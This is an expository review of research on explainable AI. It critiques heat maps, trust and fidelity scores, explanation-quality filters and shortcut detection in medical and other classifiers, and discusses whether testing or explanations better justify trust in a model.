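Individual heat maps can mislead in the same way. Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, examined 1,528 heat maps from three models. When the models named the wrong disease, the heat maps still tended to highlight real abnormalities, which a doctor might take as support for the wrong diagnosis. One model's heat maps also highlighted the abnormality in about half of the cases that the model missed. The researchers conclude that overlap between a heat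 map and radiologists' markings isn't evidence of a correct diagnosis. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* reports on a study of seven methods and ten conditions, in which heat maps were worse than clinicians at finding abnormalities.

### A trust score that rose as accuracy fell

*A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues, 2026) combines the stability and fidelity of explanations into a "Trust Score". The paper tests the score on models that predict the severity of chronic malnutrition in the regions of Madagascar from 83 features, such as rainfall and rice production.

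The researchers measured the models' performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random case from a class above a random case from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. One neural network's AUC fell from 0.999 to 0.888 when they retrained it with restrictions meant to prevent overfitting (learning accidental details of the training data). But its Trust Score rose from 0.729 to 0.807 with SHAP, and from 0.812 to 0.835 with LIME.

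Part of the problem is the formula for fidelity:

fidelity = 1 − (change in the prediction when the top features are replaced by their averages) / (original prediction)

The fidelity formula gives high values when the top features matter little to the model, although Ralinirina and colleagues describe a high value as a sign that they matter. Fidelity is 0.33 if replacing those features lowers a prediction from 0.9 to 0.3, but 0.98 if the prediction falls only to 0.88. For the original neural network, replacing LIME's top three features changed the prediction by less than 2% on average, while replacing SHAP's top three changed it by about 16%. SHAP had apparently found more influential features, but LIME got the higher Trust Score.

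Another model, built with XGBoost, had an AUC of 0.992, but SHAP sometimes gave all 83 features an importance of zero when the model was almost certain of its prediction. An explanation rate would count these predictions as explained. Replacing 3 features changed the model's predictions by the same amount as replacing 82. The researchers believe that the model was so confident that their measure stopped working. Alternatively, the model may have relied on three features or fewer, which they could have checked by replacing three features that the explainer ranked as unimportant.

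All of these numbers are unreliable. The dataset has only 253 records, and one of its four classes contains only three of them. The records cover the same 23 regions over many years, so a random split probably puts neighbouring years from one region into both the training data and the test data. If so, an AUC of 0.999 is weak evidence that the model would predict next year's malnutrition well.

### Confident predictions with poor explanations

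*Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) tests whether explanations are better when the model is more confident. The test was part of developing REX, a program that withholds a prediction if its explanation is poor. REX learns from explanations that someone has already labelled as good or poor, and from measurements of their faithfulness and stability.

The researchers report AUROC, which is another name for AUC. Here it is the chance that a random good explanation gets a higher score than a random poor one. The table compares REX with a simple method that uses the model's confidence as the score:

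| Data | Confidence | REX |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer surgery (synthetic patients) | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Sleep stages | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| Income | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| Football shots, with explanations rated by people | 0.46 | 0.64 |

A result of 0.24 means that using this model's confidence to select explanations is much worse than guessing. If you picked one good and one poor explanation at random from the sleep data, the poor one would belong to the more confident prediction about three times out of four.

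REX's results look better partly because of how the researchers made the labels. For every dataset except the football shots, an explanation counted as good only if it was faithful, stable and plausible, and REX's inputs included the measurements behind two of these three labels. REX's advantage was smaller on the football data, where people supplied the labels.

Stradiotti and colleagues say REX isn't designed to improve accuracy. It could withhold a correct prediction because the explanation was poor, or release a wrong one because the explanation was good. They suggest combining REX with a separate filter for predictions that are likely to be wrong.

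### Reading enough explanations

Step 3 takes a lot of time. A lender can generate 10,000 explanations overnight, but at five minutes each, one person would need more than 800 hours to read them. Most organisations will therefore read a sample. If a fault affects one decision in 1,000, a random sample of 200 has an 18% chance of including an affected decision. The lender would have to read about 3,000 explanations for a 95% chance, and would still have to recognise the fault.

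People who don't know the right answer are also poorly placed to judge the reasons for it. When Cho and colleagues labelled explanations of text classifiers as trustworthy or untrustworthy, they first had to guess the class of each text. They discarded 139 of the 501 texts because at least one person guessed wrong.

Cho and colleagues hoped to avoid this work with TOWER, their word-similarity metric from the first section. TOWER's results on artificially corrupted data depended on the type of corruption. For one kind of model trained on newsgroup messages, the score fell by 0.43 when the researchers added a giveaway sentence to every message, but rose by 0.22 when they deleted words.

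TOWER did much worse against human labels. People considered 21 of the 328 explanations untrustworthy. TOWER flagged 10 of them, but also raised about 60 false alarms. When it called an explanation trustworthy, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 89% if it had called every explanation trustworthy. About half of its clear mistakes came from reviews whose only classes were "positive" and "negative", which are too general to compare with the words in a review.

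This estimate of TOWER's accuracy is imprecise because it relies on only 21 untrustworthy explanations and on labels from three of the researchers. But an organisation that replaced human readers with TOWER would probably miss about half of the explanations those readers would reject.

### Shortcuts that explanations have exposed

Explanations sometimes reveal that a model relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection to that answer. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues used heat maps to show that an image classifier recognised horses partly by a copyright notice in the photographs. The newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting" and "Host" is another example.

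The most instructive example comes from a 2021 study by DeGrave and colleagues of networks that detected Covid-19 on chest X-rays, as described by Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. The networks did well on test images that came from the same sources as their training data. But heat maps highlighted the edges of the images and the markers that show which side of the body is which. DeGrave and colleagues then checked this suspicion in two ways:

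- They swapped the markers between positive and negative images. This changed the networks' outputs far more than swapping random patches of the same size.
- They tested the networks at new hospitals, where the networks lost about half of their performance.

The positive and negative images had come from different places, so a network could do well by identifying an image's source. The heat maps gave the researchers reason to suspect this, and the swaps confirmed it. The tests at new hospitals would have revealed the drop in performance without any heat maps, but not its cause.

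Oh and Jin point out that the heat maps highlighted the markers the same way they highlighted cloudy areas of the lungs. The explanation alone wasn't enough to show that the markers were a bad reason. The researchers could tell because they knew what radiologists look for.

### Faults that nobody is looking for

We can't tell from success stories how often explanations expose shortcuts, because people rarely publish cases where they looked at explanations and noticed nothing. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, therefore built models with known faults.

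One task was to estimate bone age from X-rays of hands. The researchers added a hospital tag to the X-rays of children who hadn't reached puberty, and the network learned to rely on the tag. To confirm this, they added the tag to X-rays that the network had put in other classes. They called a model faulty if this moved more than 85% of the X-rays into the pre-puberty class, and clean if it moved fewer than 10%. In other tests, they used a pattern of stripes or a blurred background instead of a tag.

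When the researchers knew about the tag and looked at tagged X-rays, heat maps highlighted it fairly well. But heat maps of untagged X-rays gave them no clear sign that anything was wrong, and all the methods had trouble with the blur. The heat maps also often highlighted the tag when the model ignored it, so someone who trusted them would have rejected good models.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some of the participants were warned about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median answers, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"):

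| What people saw | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Heat maps | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Importance of chosen concepts | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who had received no warning, explanations lowered the median rating of the faulty model from 4 to a neutral 3. But a company needs someone to reject a faulty model, and people leaned towards doing so only if they had received a warning and could see how much the model relied on particular concepts, including the shortcut itself.

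Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations can confirm a visible shortcut that you already suspect. That is useful, but there is often a simpler test. The researchers first established that the model was faulty by adding the tag to an X-ray and checking whether the output changed.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that explanations contain more information about unknown shortcuts than people can see. They trained 100 faulty and 100 clean models for each of several shortcuts, generated explanations from these models, and trained a classifier to tell whether an explanation came from a faulty model. They then tested the classifier on explanations from models left out of its training.

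The classifier was right 57% to 100% of the time, depending on the images, the shortcut and the kind of explanation, compared with 50% for guessing. For heat maps of simple 3D shapes, it was right at least 98% of the time. It even succeeded with images that didn't contain the shortcut and belonged to an unrelated class, where people could see nothing unusual in the heat map.

Adebayo and colleagues' negative result may therefore be due partly to the limits of human eyesight. But the classifier had learned from 70 models with exactly the same fault, so the experiment didn't really test whether it could detect an unknown shortcut. An auditor who had 70 such models would already know what to look for. A stronger test would be to train the classifier on models that rely on a stripe and see whether it could recognise models that rely on a square. The images were also much simpler than X-rays.

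### From good reasons to later performance

Step 5 can fail even if an expert reads every explanation and approves of all the reasons. A credit model might sensibly count missed payments against applicants but give those payments far too much weight. An expert who sees "+3 for past delinquency" can tell that the factor is relevant, but she needs repayment data to tell whether the number should be 3 or 1. Even if the weights are right today, a recession could change how often people with the same record default.

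Oh and Jin examine a related inference in science, in which researchers train a reliable model, obtain a faithful explanation of it, and conclude that the explanation describes how the world works. Oh and Jin argue that this doesn't follow even if the model is perfectly reliable and the explanation perfectly faithful. Reliability measures how well the model's predictions match what happens, and faithfulness measures how well the explanation matches the model. Neither measures whether the model works the same way as the thing it predicts.

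One of their cases also matters for reliability. Suppose that staff always position sick patients differently from healthy ones for an X-ray. Model A looks at the lungs and model B looks at the position:

| Patient | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, in the usual position for sick patients | sick | sick |
| Healthy, in the usual position for healthy patients | healthy | healthy |
| Sick, in the usual position for healthy patients | **sick** | **healthy** |

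If the third kind of patient never occurs in the data, the two models have identical test results at every hospital, however many patients are tested. To distinguish the models, someone has to create the missing case, for instance by adding signs of disease to an image of a healthy patient, or find a ward where staff position everyone the same way. Either way, they must first suspect that the position matters.

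Oh and Jin use this case to show the limits of explanations, since a faithful explanation of model B would not mark the position as a bad reason. The case also shows the limits of testing. If a hospital later changed how it positions patients, A would keep working and B would fail. A radiologist who read faithful explanations of A and B would know which model to worry about. Explanations can therefore add information that test results lack, provided that steps 2, 3 and 4 hold.

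A model can also be right about every possible input while calculating its answers in a way that doesn't match the process it models. Suppose someone stacks logs in a triangle, with 1 in the top row, 2 in the next, and so on down to *n*. A model could calculate the number of logs as *n*(*n* + 1)/2 and always be right. A faithful explanation would be that the model multiplies two numbers and halves the result, even though stacking the logs involved no multiplication.

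This hardly matters if you only want to count logs, but it matters a great deal to a scientist looking for the cause of a disease, because a treatment based on the wrong cause may not work. Oh and Jin accept that faithful explanations of a reliable model can suggest hypotheses, which scientists must then check against theory or experiments.

Oh and Jin also consider the objection that researchers could build what they know about causes into the model, so that it has to work in the same way as the disease. They reply that the explanation would then only return what the researchers had put in. Such models can still be useful, since a model forced to look at the lungs can't rely on the patient's position. But that protection comes from the researchers' knowledge of the disease, not from the explanation.

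### Whether testing is enough

Some philosophers, called reliabilists, think people can justifiably trust a system because of its record, without any explanation. In 2019, Alex John London argued that medicine already works this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and lithium helps people with bipolar disorder even though researchers still don't fully understand why. He thinks requiring explanations could harm patients if it led hospitals to choose a less accurate system.

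Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma developed a version of this view for medical AI in 2021. They argue that a doctor can be justified in believing a system's results if there is good evidence that its method is reliable. The evidence can come from validation tests, checks of how well the results hold up under different assumptions, the record of similar systems, and expert knowledge. They add that even when a result is reliable, what the doctor should do also depends on other things, such as the patient's wishes.

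The program for broken wrists illustrates the reliabilist view. Under the definition from the first section, it is trustworthy to anyone who knows its record, because it works properly and its record gives them good grounds to believe that it does. Oh and Jin agree that reliability can justify believing a prediction, and object only when scientists also make claims about causes.

Critics such as Schuster and Boge object that nobody knows how much testing is enough. The two X-ray models above show that ordinary testing could miss some faults no matter how much of it is done. The comparison with medicines is also imperfect, because aspirin stays the same from year to year, while a company can update a model overnight. Ten years of results for the old version may be weak evidence about the new one.

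These are good reasons to test more carefully, but they favour explanations less than they might seem to, because nobody knows how many explanations an auditor should read either, and an update can also change a model's reasons. The reliabilists are right that a hospital should choose a well-tested system without explanations over a well-explained system without tests. Explanations are most valuable when the hospital can't test the conditions it is worried about, such as a rare disease or a change in procedure that hasn't happened yet.

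### When an explanation metric would be evidence

An explanation metric would be evidence of reliability if it predicted failures that accuracy tests miss. Researchers could check this by following many models over time.

Suppose that they have 40 models for detecting pneumonia, all of which are 95% accurate on test images from the original hospitals. They calculate the metric for each model, divide the models into two groups by score, and then test all of them at new hospitals. The invented results below show what they might find:

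| Models | Accuracy at original hospitals | Accuracy at new hospitals, if the metric is useful | Accuracy at new hospitals, if it isn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 with the highest scores | 95% | 91% | 86% |
| 20 with the lowest scores | 95% | 81% | 86% |

In the third column, a hospital that knew only the original accuracy would expect 86% from any of the models. If it also knew each model's score on the metric, it could choose one likely to reach 91%. In the last column, the metric might still measure faithfulness perfectly, but it wouldn't help the hospital choose a model.

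A similar test would work for individual decisions. Suppose a model is 90% confident in each of 300 decisions, and 30 of them are wrong. If 20 of the mistakes are among the 100 decisions with the worst explanations, those decisions have an error rate of 20%, compared with 5% for the rest. Explanation quality would then help identify likely mistakes, which the model's confidence can't do because it is the same for every decision. Researchers could run this test on REX by checking whether the predictions it withholds are wrong more often than equally confident ones that it releases.

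Researchers running such a study should fix the metric's settings before they see the results. They should include naturally occurring faults as well as planted ones, since TOWER detected some kinds of artificial corruption but did badly on real classifiers. They should also compare the metric with simpler ways to predict performance. If testing a model on 200 images from a new hospital predicts the model's later performance just as well, the hospital doesn't need the metric.

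The studies in this section don't provide this evidence. Mayrhuber and colleagues, Venugopal, and Ralinirina and colleagues all compared explanation scores with performance on the data at hand, for a few models or datasets. DeGrave and colleagues come closest, because their heat maps pointed to a weakness that later appeared at new hospitals, but one correct warning doesn't show how reliable such warnings are. Adebayo and colleagues found that heat maps can highlight a tag that the model ignores, so researchers would also have to count how often suspicious heat maps are false alarms.
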